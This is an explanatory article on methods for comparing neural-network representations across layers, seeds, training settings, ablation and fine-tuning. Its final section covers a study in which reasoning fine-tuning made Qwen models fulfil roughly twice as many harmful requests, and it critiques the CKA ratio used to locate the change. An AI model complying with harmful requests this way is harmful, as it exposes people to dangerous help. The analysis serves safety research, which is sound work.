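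The rates are not comparable across kinds of corruption either. If each character has a 5% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 5% when whole words are replaced at the same rate. A slope per percentage point can therefore be used to compare layers under one kind of corruption, but not to compare different kinds.

In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) found that, in two language models, restoring the activations from the clean text tended to help least in the layers that typos and similar errors changed most. A large change therefore does not identify the layer where a repair would help.

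### Finite changes and derivatives

The sensitivity slope summarizes a layer's response to changes of very different sizes, from faint noise to noise louder than the voice. Measures of local sensitivity use derivatives instead, which describe the response to a vanishingly small change. For a layer f and an input x, the Jacobian J is the table of derivatives of every unit with respect to every input number. For a short step of length ε in direction v,

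‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖² ≈ ε² vᵀJᵀJv

The matrix JᵀJ, known as the pullback metric, gives the layer's sensitivity at x in every direction. CKA applied to noisy recordings reflects sensitivity only in the directions in which the noise changes the input.

The toy network from the first section shows both the use of this measure and its limit. At the input (2, 1), both hidden units are active and J has the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1). JᵀJ is then 2 times the identity matrix, so the layer is equally sensitive in all directions. At (0, 1), unit 1 outputs zero and stays at zero under small input changes, so J has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). If we raise the first input number slightly and lower the second by the same amount, the layer doesn't respond. But if we go further in that direction, to (2, −1), unit 1 rises from 0 to 3, which the derivative at (0, 1) doesn't predict.

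CKA has the opposite weakness and barely responds to very small changes. It reaches its maximum of 1 when nothing has changed, and a smooth curve is flat at its maximum, so the drop grows with the square of the change. In the two-unit example, shrinking the second unit by 5% lowers CKA by 0.0013, and shrinking it by 10% lowers CKA by 0.0055, about four times as much. Reducing the noise by ten decibels cuts its amplitude to about a third. Once the noise has little effect, each such reduction brings the score about ten times closer to 1, which is one reason curves level off where the noise is mild.

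In *Beyond Activation Alignment*, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026) use derivatives to measure how similar two layers are. They choose a set of input directions, average JᵀJ over a data set for those directions, where J is a layer's Jacobian, and compare the resulting matrices. The score falls as the ratios between the two layers' sensitivities move away from 1. If one layer's squared response is twice the other's in every direction, the score is 0.5. The result depends on the choice of directions, because two layers can be equally sensitive to changes in brightness but differ in their sensitivity to small deformations of the image.

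The layer-matching test used small image networks trained independently of one another. The sensitivity-based score identified the right layer 93.8% of the time with the 768 directions along which the data vary most, and 85.1% of the time with random directions. Linear CKA, which compares activations, reached 94.4%. With well-chosen directions, a layer's sensitivities therefore identify it about as well as its activations do.

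Derivatives were more distinctive when Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani compared ordinary image networks with networks of the same architecture trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny input changes designed to cause errors. The researchers found the directions in which the two groups' average sensitivities differed most and turned them into smooth image distortions. On images and networks not used in the search, these distortions separated the groups far better than distortions built from random contrasts.

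The derivative and the slope suit different questions. An engineer studying how a hearing aid's network behaves in a loud restaurant needs the level-by-level sweep, because the noise there is far outside the range in which derivatives are accurate. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani acknowledge that their framework doesn't capture strongly nonlinear responses to finite changes. The derivative is the better starting point for studying adversarial attacks, because the relevant changes are tiny and the dangerous direction is unknown in advance.

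## Changing one training setting and training again

To study how the training data, layer width or optimizer shapes a network's representations, an experimenter has to train new networks under each condition, because changing the input can't show these effects. Every training run adds chance differences, so one network per condition is not enough.

The experimenter trains several networks per condition from different seeds, runs the same probe inputs through all of them, and computes the similarity of every pair of networks at each layer. With ten networks in each of two conditions, there are 45 scores per layer within the first condition, 45 within the second and 100 between the two. The averages of these three groups are W₁, W₂ and B, which are used to calculate the effect E. The test on condition labels then shows whether E could be due to chance.

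### What two runs with different seeds share

Networks trained with the same settings agree mainly on their largest principal components. Kornblith and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds, took the principal components of a layer in one network, and multiplied each by the Gram matrix of the same layer in another. If the second network represents a component in the same way, the multiplication changes its length but not its direction. Only the large components kept their direction. In the last hidden layer, which had 64 units, the two networks shared about ten dimensions, which is also the number of classes in CIFAR-10.

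That number might reflect only similarity in how the networks separate the classes. Kornblith and colleagues tested this on a similar set of networks by computing CKA separately on the images of each of the ten classes, so that differences between classes couldn't contribute, and averaging the results. The averages were close to the scores for all images together, so the networks were also similar in which images within a class they represented as alike.

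### Training data and width

In the comparison of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 training, early layers agreed and later ones did not. The networks had eight convolutional layers, a pooling layer and an output layer, and their accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 93.9%. When the training data are the changed factor, the choice of probe inputs matters because each group of networks was trained on images from only one of the data sets. Kornblith and colleagues therefore computed the whole profile twice, once on the test images of each data set.

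*Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data* (Ljungqvist, Nordander and colleagues, 2023) also compares trained networks with untrained ones. In the published curves, trained networks have similarity scores close to 1 with each other in the first four layers, whatever their training data, and the scores drop after about the sixth. Trained and untrained networks score about 0.8 in the first layer and near zero in the last. Since the first layer scores about 0.8 even when one network is untrained, only the rise from 0.8 to 1 is evidence that training on the two data sets had the same effect on that layer. The evidence is stronger in the third and fourth layers because the untrained baseline is lower there.

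The drop in the later layers could have more than one cause. CIFAR-100 has different objects from CIFAR-10, but it also has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many training images per class. To find out which difference matters, an experimenter could train a third group on ten classes from CIFAR-100.

For the width experiment, Kornblith and colleagues gave all eight convolutional layers the same number of channels and varied that number. They compared each network with others of the same width and with the widest network they trained. Both similarity scores rose toward 1 as the networks got wider, and early layers approached 1 at smaller widths than later layers did. Networks were generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest one.

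So width changes the replicate similarity itself. Same-width pairs are generally more similar than different-width pairs, which suggests that E is above zero, but part of that effect comes from narrow networks varying more from run to run.

The similarity measure itself may also account for some of the rise. Chance similarity grows with the number of units, and an extra channel adds 1,024 units to each of the first layers of these networks but only 36 to each of the last convolutional layers. Ordinary CKA could therefore approach 1 sooner in early layers even if the underlying similarity did not. The distortion is probably smaller than it would be for random numbers, and debiased CKA would show how much of the pattern remains once it is corrected.

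### Real and synthetic images

Ljungqvist and colleagues asked which layers of an object detector depend on whether its training images are real. Their detector, YOLOv3, has 107 layers. A backbone extracts features from the image, and a head uses them to draw and label boxes around objects. They trained one version on photographs taken from cars and another on street scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They also trained a third on the game images, but froze its backbone so that training changed only the head.

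All three backbones started from the same weights, pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The experiment therefore mixes designs, with heads trained from scratch and backbones that either trained further or stayed fixed. Ljungqvist and colleagues ran everything with two seeds and used 200 of the real driving photographs as probe images.

With a shared seed, the real-image detector and each of the synthetic ones scored above 0.9 in the first 13 layers. They scored below 0.35 from layer 62 to layer 85, and between 0.05 and 0.2 in the three layers that output the boxes. The averages for each seed are below.

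| Pair of detectors | Backbone | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Real and synthetic | 0.69, 0.71 | 0.34, 0.30 |
| Real and synthetic with frozen backbone | 0.69, 0.73 | 0.29, 0.31 |
| Synthetic and synthetic with frozen backbone | 0.83, 0.85 | 0.61, 0.65 |

The frozen backbone's weights never changed, so its similarity to another backbone shows how far that one moved from their shared starting point. The backbone trained on real photographs moved further (similarities of 0.69 and 0.73) than the one trained on game images (0.83 and 0.85). The gap of about 0.3 between the real and synthetic backbones is not evidence that synthetic images distort a backbone, because most of the movement may have happened in the detector trained without them. The probe images could have contributed to that detector's larger measured movement, because they resemble the photographs it was trained on.

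The head gives clearer evidence. Two heads trained on the same game images scored 0.61 and 0.65, although only one had a frozen backbone. Heads trained on different kinds of images scored about 0.3. Accuracy also depended on the training images. On the real photographs, the real-image detector had a mean average precision (a standard detection score from 0 to 1) of 0.43, while both synthetic versions had about 0.12.

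Even so, the experiment uses only one real and one synthetic data set, which differ in realism but also in other ways, such as the city shown and the number of images. Ljungqvist and colleagues suggest comparing groups of several real and several synthetic data sets. To save memory, the probe images were also only 32 by 32 pixels, while the training images were 416 by 416. At the smaller size, layers 62 to 85 have only one spatial position. The low scores in these layers persisted with images of 64 and 128 pixels, so the small size alone does not explain them.

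The shared seed affected the profile too. When Ljungqvist and colleagues compared a real-image detector from one seed with a synthetic one from the other, the early layers no longer scored close to 1, and the last layers scored higher than they had with a shared seed. An experimenter who uses only matched seeds would miss this.

### Architecture

Layers in two different architectures rarely correspond one to one. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by using recurrent networks, which update a single layer of units at every time step. The study combined four recurrent architectures with two activation functions (the nonlinear function that each unit applies), three layer sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. Training each of the 96 configurations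 with 30 seeds produced 2,880 networks per task.

The three tasks were to remember the last signal on each of three inputs, to produce a sine wave of a requested frequency, and to add up one of two noisy inputs while ignoring the other. The representations clustered by architecture and by activation function in all three tasks. The main measure was SVCCA, and CKA gave similar clusters.

In the adding task, the researchers also tested untrained networks. Trained and untrained networks that used a rectifier activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, were on average more similar to each other than to networks that used the S-shaped tanh function. A measured difference between networks with different activation functions could therefore come from the shape of the function rather than from what the networks learned. If the changed factor is the architecture, each condition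 needs its own untrained baseline.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues then compared the networks' fixed points, the states in which a network stays if its input doesn't change. In the memory task, a typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of values of the three remembered signals. The routes between fixed points were very similar across architectures. So the architectures differed in the geometry of their representations, but much less in how the networks moved between memories.

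In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) also avoided matching layers between architectures, by comparing each layer only with itself at other points in the same training run. They then compared the resulting patterns across architectures. They used ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a Transformer for images. Most models were trained for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data), continuing long after they had fitted every training image.

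For each layer, they drew a square diagram whose entry for epochs t and t′ is the CKA between that layer at t and at t′. A period in which the layer changes little appears as a block of high similarity, and a sudden change appears as a border between blocks. The blocks were clearer in the Transformer than in ResNet-18. The Transformer's borders fell at about the same epochs in all layers, while ResNet-18's layers changed at different times.

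Sharon and Dar link the blocks to three phases of training: learning general features, memorizing unusual or mislabeled images, and changing further after the training error is almost zero. They place the border between the last two phases where the training error falls below 0.001, which doesn't depend on CKA. They set the border between the first two by hand, partly by looking at the CKA diagrams, so its agreement with the blocks is weaker evidence for the link.

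### Optimizer

The same study compared two optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so weights with small gradients move almost as fast as weights with large ones. In ResNet-18, SGD produced clearer blocks, with more abrupt changes between them, than Adam did.

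Adam also made ResNet-18's first layer more similar to a random, untrained layer once the network had fitted its training data than it had been at the epochs with the best test accuracy. This happened only in sufficiently wide networks and not with SGD. The resemblance extended to random layers from other seeds. Ljungqvist and colleagues interpret the results of Kornblith and colleagues as showing that the first layers of two untrained networks already have a similarity score near 1, which makes this resemblance less surprising.

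SGD and Adam differ in several ways, so Sharon and Dar changed one part of Adam to find the cause. Adam's step for a weight is roughly

step = η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m a running average of the weight's gradients, v a running average of their squares, and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the division cancels the size of the gradient. When they raised ε to 0.01, far above most gradients, the denominator became almost the same for every weight, and the first-layer effect disappeared.

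They conclude that the effect requires this adaptive division. But the larger ε also shrinks the weight updates at the same learning rate. For a weight with a steady gradient of 0.0001, the step falls from η to about 0.01η. After the same number of epochs, the network may therefore be at an earlier stage of training. A run with the larger ε and a higher learning rate would separate the two explanations.

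### How small a change makes two runs diverge

Kwok and colleagues trained two copies of an image network, a ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 and found that changing a single weight can make the copies diverge. They also varied the size and timing of this perturbation. Without it, the copies stayed identical, so any difference at the end came from the perturbation.

Besides loss barriers, they measured how far apart the representations were in the last block of layers, using 1,000 images and the angular version of CKA:

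distance = arccos(CKA)

The distance is 0 for a perfect match and π/2, about 1.57, for a CKA of 0. It spreads out the scores near 1, so a CKA of 0.99 gives a distance of 0.14 and a CKA of 0.90 gives 0.45.

Earlier and larger perturbations led to larger distances, and pairs with larger distances tended to have higher barriers. At the start of training, a perturbation 0.01% the size of the initial weights was enough to cause a large barrier, while halfway through it took about 10%. Even pairs without a barrier had a distance above 0, so representations can differ a little between networks that reached the same region of solutions. The measurement covers only the last block, so it can't show whether the early layers also diverged.

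At the start of training, a random perturbation and a perturbation along the gradient of one extra batch both caused high barriers. Later, the network was more robust to random perturbations than to those along a gradient, the kind that ordinary training noise produces.

A network's sensitivity also depended on its training settings. Training was more stable with larger batches, a wider and shallower network, or a longer warm-up (the initial period when the learning rate rises to its full value). It was less stable with Adam or with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Combining the wide network with the long warm-up helped more than either alone, but perturbations at the start of training still caused barriers.

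Changing one of these settings can therefore change how much replicates differ, as changing width does, even if it doesn't change what they learn on average. Experimenters could reduce this variation by training one network past the sensitive early period, copying it and changing the setting only from then on. They would need fewer runs to detect a small effect, but they would miss any effect of changing the setting during the early period.

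### Why a single setting is hard to isolate

Changing one training setting changes other things too. Doubling a network's width gives most layers about four times as many weights. Quadrupling the batch size means the network trains on four times as many images in the same number of steps. Changing the optimizer means changing the learning rate as well. Kwok and colleagues used 0.1 for SGD and 0.003 for Adam, since the same rate leads to very different steps in the two optimizers.

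An experimenter who changes one training setting can keep all the others fixed, but this may put one condition at a disadvantage if those settings happen to suit the other. The alternative is to tune the other settings separately for each condition. Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched for the best learning-rate schedule for each of their 96 configurations. Kornblith and colleagues tuned their networks separately with and without batch normalization, a step that rescales activations during training. Kornblith's two groups of networks learned similar representations, with the largest difference in the last convolutional layer, although their accuracies differed (93.9% and 91.5%).

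Tuning the learning rate separately for each condition compares the conditions at their best, which is the comparison an engineer choosing between architectures wants. But the measured effect then includes the effect of any change in learning rate. If the same layers change with and without separate tuning, that result doesn't depend on the tuning choice.

A single-factor experiment also measures the effect only at the chosen values of the other settings. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained networks in all 96 combinations of the settings they varied, so it is possible to check, for example, whether the activation function matters as much in a large network as in a small one. Few experimenters have enough compute to train every combination with large models.

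### Matching runs on steps, loss or accuracy

Changing the learning rate changes how far the weights move in a given number of steps, and usually also the final loss (the error that training reduces). Whether two runs are comparable therefore depends on when each one stops.

Suppose a layer has two units that learn to respond to two unrelated features of the input, which vary equally. Each unit's response is its feature times a strength, s₁ or s₂. Both strengths start at 0 and should reach 1, but the first feature counts ten times as much in the loss:

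loss = ½(1 − s₁)² + 0.05(1 − s₂)²

Each step of gradient descent adds η(1 − s₁) to the first strength and 0.1η(1 − s₂) to the second. The reference run lasts 50 steps, with a learning rate of η = 0.1.

| Run | s₁ | s₂ | Loss | CKA with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.018 | 1 |
| Double learning rate, same steps | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.007 | 0.97 |
| Double learning rate, same loss (25 steps) | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.018 | 1.00 |
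| Equal speed for both units, same loss | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.018 | 0.81 |

The learning rate appears to have changed the representation when the runs are compared at the same step. This effect disappears when they are compared at the same loss, because the faster run passes through almost the same states in half the steps. The last row represents an optimizer that moves both strengths at the same speed, as Adam roughly would at first. Its run has a very different balance between the units even at the same loss, so matching on loss does not remove the difference.

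In real networks, a higher learning rate can also lead to a different solution instead of reaching the same one sooner. As the example shows, a difference at equal steps is not by itself evidence of a different solution. Matching on steps is still the right choice for measuring what a fixed training budget produces.

Kwok and colleagues mainly matched networks on loss. They chose the training length for each setting so that the average training loss fell below about 0.15, which took between 10,000 and 25,000 steps, and all settings ended with test accuracies of 88% to 90%. Because they matched on loss, the amount of training data differed between settings. The runs with a batch size of 512 processed 5.1 million images in 10,000 steps, while the standard runs, with a batch size of 128, processed 3.2 million in 25,000. They found no relation between their results and either training length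 or final performance.

Accuracy is a looser criterion than loss. In Sharon and Dar's long training runs, representations kept changing after the networks had fitted almost every training image, so two networks with 100% training accuracy can be at very different stages. Test accuracy can also mislead. If some labels are wrong, it may rise while the network learns general features and fall as the network memorizes the errors, so the same value can occur both before and after memorization.

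Distance between weights isn't a reliable substitute either. Kwok and colleagues found that it was closely related to the loss barrier between two copies across their image networks, but had little or no relation to it in fine-tuned language models.

Saving each network at many points during training lets the experimenter compare the conditions at equal steps and at equal loss without retraining. If a layer differs in both comparisons, that is good evidence that the setting affects more than training speed. If the difference disappears at equal loss, the setting mostly made training faster or slower.

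### Removing a component or training without it

When the factor is a component, such as a block of layers, the experimenter can either delete it from a trained network, which researchers call ablation, or train a new network without it. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, compared the two methods and found that their results can differ by a factor of eight or more.

The networks in this study read a genome and assign each position to one of two populations. They are convolutional, so each layer combines only nearby positions, and a stack of blocks with increasingly wide spacing lets the network use more distant ones. Each block adds its output to its input, so deleting a block passes its input through unchanged. On simulated genomes, deleting the long-range blocks from trained networks lowered accuracy by 0.351, while training networks without them lowered it by only 0.042. On real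 human genomes, the losses were 0.292 and 0.018, respectively.

The normalization layers explain this. They subtract a mean from the activations and divide by their standard deviation. If a layer computes the mean and standard deviation over the whole sequence, every position receives information about all the others, even when the convolutions have a short range. This information is mostly just the share of positions that belong to each population, but that is often enough when labels come in long runs. In a simpler artificial task, a network with a range of only nine positions reached an accuracy of 0.967. The best possible accuracy was 0.976 with the whole sequence and at most 0.548 with nine positions alone.

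Each long-range block contains its own normalization layers, so deleting the block removes them too. The remaining layers can't make up for the loss because their weights were trained with the block in place. A network trained without the block learns to get the same information from the normalization layers it still has.

Tian tested this by changing only the type of normalization, at one level of difficulty and with three seeds.

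| Normalization | Loss from deletion | Loss after retraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.425 | 0.374 | 1.1 |
| Within each position | 0.437 | 0.374 | 1.2 |
| Batch, with fixed statistics after training | 0.466 | 0.369 | 1.3 |
| Over the sequence, each channel separately | 0.417 | 0.042 | 9.8 |
| Over the sequence, channels in groups | 0.410 | 0.045 | 9.1 |

In the first three rows, no information passes through the normalization when the trained network labels a new sequence, and the two methods give nearly the same result. In the last two, the loss from deletion is about the same as in the first three, but retraining recovers most of it. Deleting blocks without retraining would show almost no difference among the five networks.

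Deletion and retraining also gave different results for how the blocks' importance depends on task difficulty. For this test, Tian removed fewer blocks and measured the share of the network's above-chance accuracy that remained. After deletion, this share fell from 0.79 on the easiest task to 0.28 on the hardest, but after retraining it fell only from 0.97 to 0.90. Judging by deletion alone, hard tasks would seem to depend far more on long-range blocks than easy tasks do.

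Both methods give correct numbers. Deletion measures how much one trained network relies on the block, including everything that passes through it. Retraining measures how much the block adds when the rest of the network can adapt. Deletion is therefore the right test for understanding or repairing an existing model, and retraining is the right one for designing a new model. The difference between the two results may have another sign or size in other networks. For example, the remaining components may compensate immediately for a deletion, which then understates what the deleted part normally does.

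The two methods also call for different comparisons of representations. Deletion leaves the remaining weights unchanged, so units correspond and the experimenter can compare activations directly. However, the later layers now receive input unlike any they received in training, and a large change there may be a reaction to that unfamiliarity. After retraining, the layers have adapted, but units no longer correspond, and a change must exceed the variation between seeds to count as an effect of the new setting. Tian's retrained networks lost little accuracy, but this doesn't show how much their remaining layers had to reorganize. Comparing them with the full networks layer by layer, using several seeds of each, could show this.

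## Following one model through further training

A model's units largely keep their roles during further training, unlike those of networks retrained from scratch. The experimenter can therefore subtract each old response from the new one to measure the size and direction of the change.

### What the shared starting point adds

Let xᵢ be a layer's response to probe input i before the training and yᵢ its response afterwards, with means x̄ and ȳ over n inputs. The total squared movement has two parts:

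Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖² = n‖ȳ − x̄‖² + Σᵢ ‖(yᵢ − ȳ) − (xᵢ − x̄)‖²

The first part is a shift that all inputs share, which CKA does not detect because it subtracts the means. The second part is each input's own movement, which CKA detects unless it amounts to a rotation or uniform rescaling of the layer.

The shared shift can be large. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports it alongside cosine similarity and CKA for language models before and after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. In a 40-layer model, the shift stayed below 1 in most layers but exceeded 12 in the last five. Activations in many language models also grow toward the output, so the experimenter should divide each layer's shift by the typical length of that layer's activations before comparing layers.

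Direct measures also require little enough computation to repeat during training. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) computed the cosine between current and original activations after every 400 training examples, using 100 held-out inputs per task. Training on each of the four tasks started from a fresh copy of the same model, so drift was measured against the same reference in all four.

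These comparisons assume that units have kept their roles. To test this, the experimenter can train a classifier on the original activations and apply it unchanged to the new ones. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) did this with BERT, using classifiers that recognize a word's semantic classes, and also trained new classifiers on the fine-tuned activations. Fine-tuning strongly affected the top layers, and the old classifiers' scores fell more than the new ones'. After fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, a new classifier at layer 11 still scored 0.735, only 0.100 below the score before fine-tuning. Some of the information had therefore stayed in the layer but moved to directions that the old classifier didn't use.

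*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. They kept this dictionary fixed while the model trained. The share of variance it left unexplained rose only from 0.521 to 0.539, so it described the activations almost as well after training as before. But it missed about half the variance even before training, and units could have changed roles in that half. The model did change which features it used. The overlap between the sets of active features before and after training, measured as shared features divided by all features in either set, fell to 0.716. The largest drift of any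 feature was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27.

The original model is the natural reference, but a fine-tuned model that stays closer to it isn't necessarily better. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to judge answers, using labels from a weaker model and a penalty for moving away from its original state. A very strong penalty kept the model's layers most similar to the original, as measured by CKA and CCA, but restricted learning. The best version had moved a moderate distance from the original.

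### Testing where an image network forgets

The forgetting study by Ramasesh and colleagues combined before-and-after CKA with experiments that tested what the scores meant. They trained image networks of three types, VGG, which has no skip connections, and ResNet and DenseNet, which have them. The first task was to distinguish airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer, and the second was to distinguish dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each task had its own output layer on top of a shared body. Training on each task typically lasted 30 passes through the data, long enough to fit the training images.

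They also ran a version that kept the same labels and changed only the pictures. A network might learn to recognize aquatic mammals from dolphins in the first task and from whales in the second. This version had a single output layer, so the results couldn't depend on switching between two. The CKA profile described earlier, with little change near the input and much more near the output, appeared in both versions and all three architectures.

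A drop in CKA could still be harmless, so Ramasesh and colleagues tested directly how the layers affected accuracy. When they froze the lowest layers during the second task, the network learned that task almost as well, so it hadn't needed to change them. In the test mentioned earlier, restoring the upper layers' old weights recovered much more first-task accuracy than restoring the lowest layers' did. In a third test, they kept the lower layers as the second task had left them, restored the layers above, and retrained only those upper layers on the first task. Retraining the last few stages was enough to recover nearly all the lost accuracy.

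They then fitted a linear classifier to the internal activations of the network that had forgotten the first task. The table gives accuracy on that task, where guessing would score 0.20.

| | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second task | 0.797 | 0.771 | 0.869 |
| After the second task | 0.588 | 0.592 | 0.475 |
| Linear classifier on activations after the second task | 0.790 | 0.759 | 0.802 |
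| Linear classifier on an untrained network | 0.543 | 0.420 | 0.447 |

The network still contained most of the information needed for the first task, although its output no longer used that information. The new classifier relied more on earlier layers than a classifier fitted before the second task, which matches the CKA profile.

Two common remedies for forgetting have effects consistent with this finding. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to weights that were important for the first task, and replay mixes some of the old images into the new training data. CKA in the upper layers rose as Ramasesh and colleagues made either remedy stronger.

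They also worked out a simplified case in which only the last layer's weights train. One training step then changes the output for an old input x by

Δf(x) = −η Σ Θ(x, x′) · ∂L/∂f(x′)

The sum runs over the new training examples x′, η is the learning rate, L is the loss, and Θ(x, x′) is the dot product of the features of x and x′. The output for an old input x therefore changes only if the features of x overlap with those of the new data. When the features for the second task were rotated to remove this overlap, the last layer's weights changed considerably, but the network forgot nothing. The change measured in a before-and-after comparison can therefore depend on how closely the probe inputs resemble the new training data.

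### An early study of BERT

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) measured this dependence in a language model in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* They fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT separately on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and working out the grammatical links between words (parsing). They used RSA, with cosines between the activations for 5,000 tokens. To reduce the effect of chance, they repeated the original pretraining three times and averaged the results.

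On sentences from Wikipedia, the lower layers barely changed. The sentence-judging model still had a similarity of 0.84 with the original at its second-to-last layer. The question-answering model stayed close to the original through layer 7 and then dropped steeply, while the parsing model diverged from it at layers 4 and 5. Experiments that froze layers showed the same order. Accuracy in judging sentences held up until the last two layers were also frozen, question answering needed more than three trainable layers, and parsing accuracy fell soonest.

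The internal representations of both the sentence-judging and the question-answering models differed much more from the original model's on text like their training data than on Wikipedia. An experimenter who tests a fine-tuned model only on general text may therefore conclude that training changed little.

### Safety loss after reasoning training

A round of training can shift a model's representations of some inputs more than others, so an experimenter can compare two sets of probe inputs to see which one the training affected more. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* to study why reasoning training can make a language model less safe even when the training data contain nothing harmful.

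Researchers fine-tuned the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 10,000 answers to math, coding and general reasoning problems, each with a long thinking trace before the final answer. They gave the models 300 harmful requests before and after this training. The share of requests fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7B model. Similar training did not make the 14B Qwen model, a Gemma model or a Ministral model more likely to fulfill harmful requests.

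To locate the change, Zhu and colleagues computed each layer's CKA between the original and fine-tuned models, once on the 300 harmful requests and once on 300 ordinary instructions. They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to start its answer, and divided one CKA distance by the other:

r = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

In the 3B model, the ratio was high from layer 20 to layer 26 and peaked at 2.27 in layer 23. In the 7B model, it was between 1.25 and 1.50 in layers 15 to 19 and below 1 from layer 21 on. The last column of the table below shows the difference between the two distances instead of their ratio.

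| Model and layer | Distance, harmful | Distance, harmless | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, layer 6 | 0.024 | 0.011 | 2.21 | 0.013 |
| 3B, layer 14 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.87 | −0.011 |
| 3B, layer 23 | 0.181 | 0.080 | 2.27 | 0.101 |
| 3B, layer 30 | 0.407 | 0.332 | 1.22 | 0.075 |
| 3B, layer 35 | 0.541 | 0.528 | 1.02 | 0.013 |
| 7B, layer 17 | 0.220 | 0.147 | 1.50 | 0.073 |
| 7B, layer 26 | 0.287 | 0.406 | 0.71 | −0.119 |

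The 3B model changed more in its last layer than in layer 23. Both distances grew toward the output and exceeded 0.5 in the last layer, but they were almost equal there. Measuring the distance on harmful prompts alone would have singled out the end of the network instead of layer 23.

Zhu and colleagues trained two separate linear classifiers, or probes, at every layer of each original and fine-tuned model. The first distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, and its accuracy stayed at about 0.98 after fine-tuning in both model sizes. The second used only the harmful prompts and predicted whether the model would refuse or comply. In the original models, its peak layers did better than always guessing the more common outcome, which was refusal. After fine-tuning, no layer did better than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models still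 recognize harmful requests but no longer act reliably on that recognition.

The second probe's result is weaker evidence than the first's. The original 3B model complied with only about 26 of the 300 requests, so always guessing refusal was right 91% of the time. The probe first beat this baseline at layer 18, by 0.6 percentage points, or about two prompts. It also failed at every layer after fine-tuning, so its failure isn't specific to the layers where the ratio peaks.

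The thinking traces suggest another explanation for the failure. The original models never wrote them. After fine-tuning, the 3B model wrote traces for 46% of the harmful requests, and 42% of its answers with a trace were harmful, compared with 2% of those without. If whether the model complies is determined only as it writes the trace, its representation of the prompt's last token can't yet contain that outcome.

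### What the harmful-to-harmless ratio assumes

Each CKA distance compares the model before and after further training, so the ratio compares two changes. The ratio is meant to remove the effect of general adaptation. Every training answer began with a thinking trace, so the model learned to start answers differently, which would change its representation at the last token of any prompt. This effect cancels if it multiplies both distances by the same factor.

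If the general change adds the same amount to both distances, the ratio moves toward 1 instead. Suppose training moves harmful prompts by 0.05 more than harmless ones. With a general change of 0.05, the ratio is 0.10/0.05 = 2, but with a general change of 0.50, it is 0.55/0.50 = 1.1. The difference can therefore be sizable in the last layers even when the ratio is near 1. At layer 30 of the 3B model, the ratio is only 1.22, but the extra distance on harmful prompts is 0.075, three quarters of its value at layer 23. In early layers, the ratio can be high even when the difference is tiny. Layer 6 has a ratio of 2.21, almost as high as the peak, but both distances are tiny, and Zhu and colleagues treat such values as noise. Reporting the difference alongside the ratio lets readers spot both problems.

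The ratio also assumes chance similarity is equal on the two prompt sets. With 300 prompts and 2,048 units, random matrices would have a CKA of 0.87. Some layers of the 3B model scored below 0.5, so their chance level must be much lower, but it could still differ between the prompt sets. If c is the chance level and s is the similarity beyond chance, the raw distance is (1 − c)(1 − s). When s is the same for both sets, the ratio is (1 − c) for harmful prompts divided by (1 − c) for harmless ones.

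Unequal chance levels alone could produce the peak of 2.27 only if the chance level on harmless prompts were at least 0.56. By the shuffling formula given earlier, the activations would then have to vary along about 167 effective directions, which would be a lot for a trained layer and 300 prompts. A ratio of 1.25 requires a chance level of only 0.20, or about 60 directions. Unequal chance levels therefore probably don't explain the peak in the 3B model, but they could more plausibly explain the lower values in the 7B model. Using debiased CKA would largely remove this doubt.

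The comparison also assumes that the same change in activations would produce the same CKA distance on both prompt sets, which is harder to check. Suppose the original activations vary along one direction with variance v, and training adds unrelated variation of variance 1 along another. CKA is then v/√(v² + 1). The distance is 0.03 for v = 4 and 0.11 for v = 2, so the ratio is about 3.5 even though training added the same variation to both sets. Harmful requests could well be the less varied set, since the original models refused most of them. The experimenter can check this by comparing the variance of the original activations on the two sets.

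Similarity to the training data probably has the opposite effect, lowering the ratios. Merchant and colleagues found that representations move more for inputs that resemble the training data, and ordinary instructions are closer to math and coding problems than harmful requests are. This could explain the ratios below 1 in the late layers of the 7B model. It also makes ratios above 1 somewhat more surprising.

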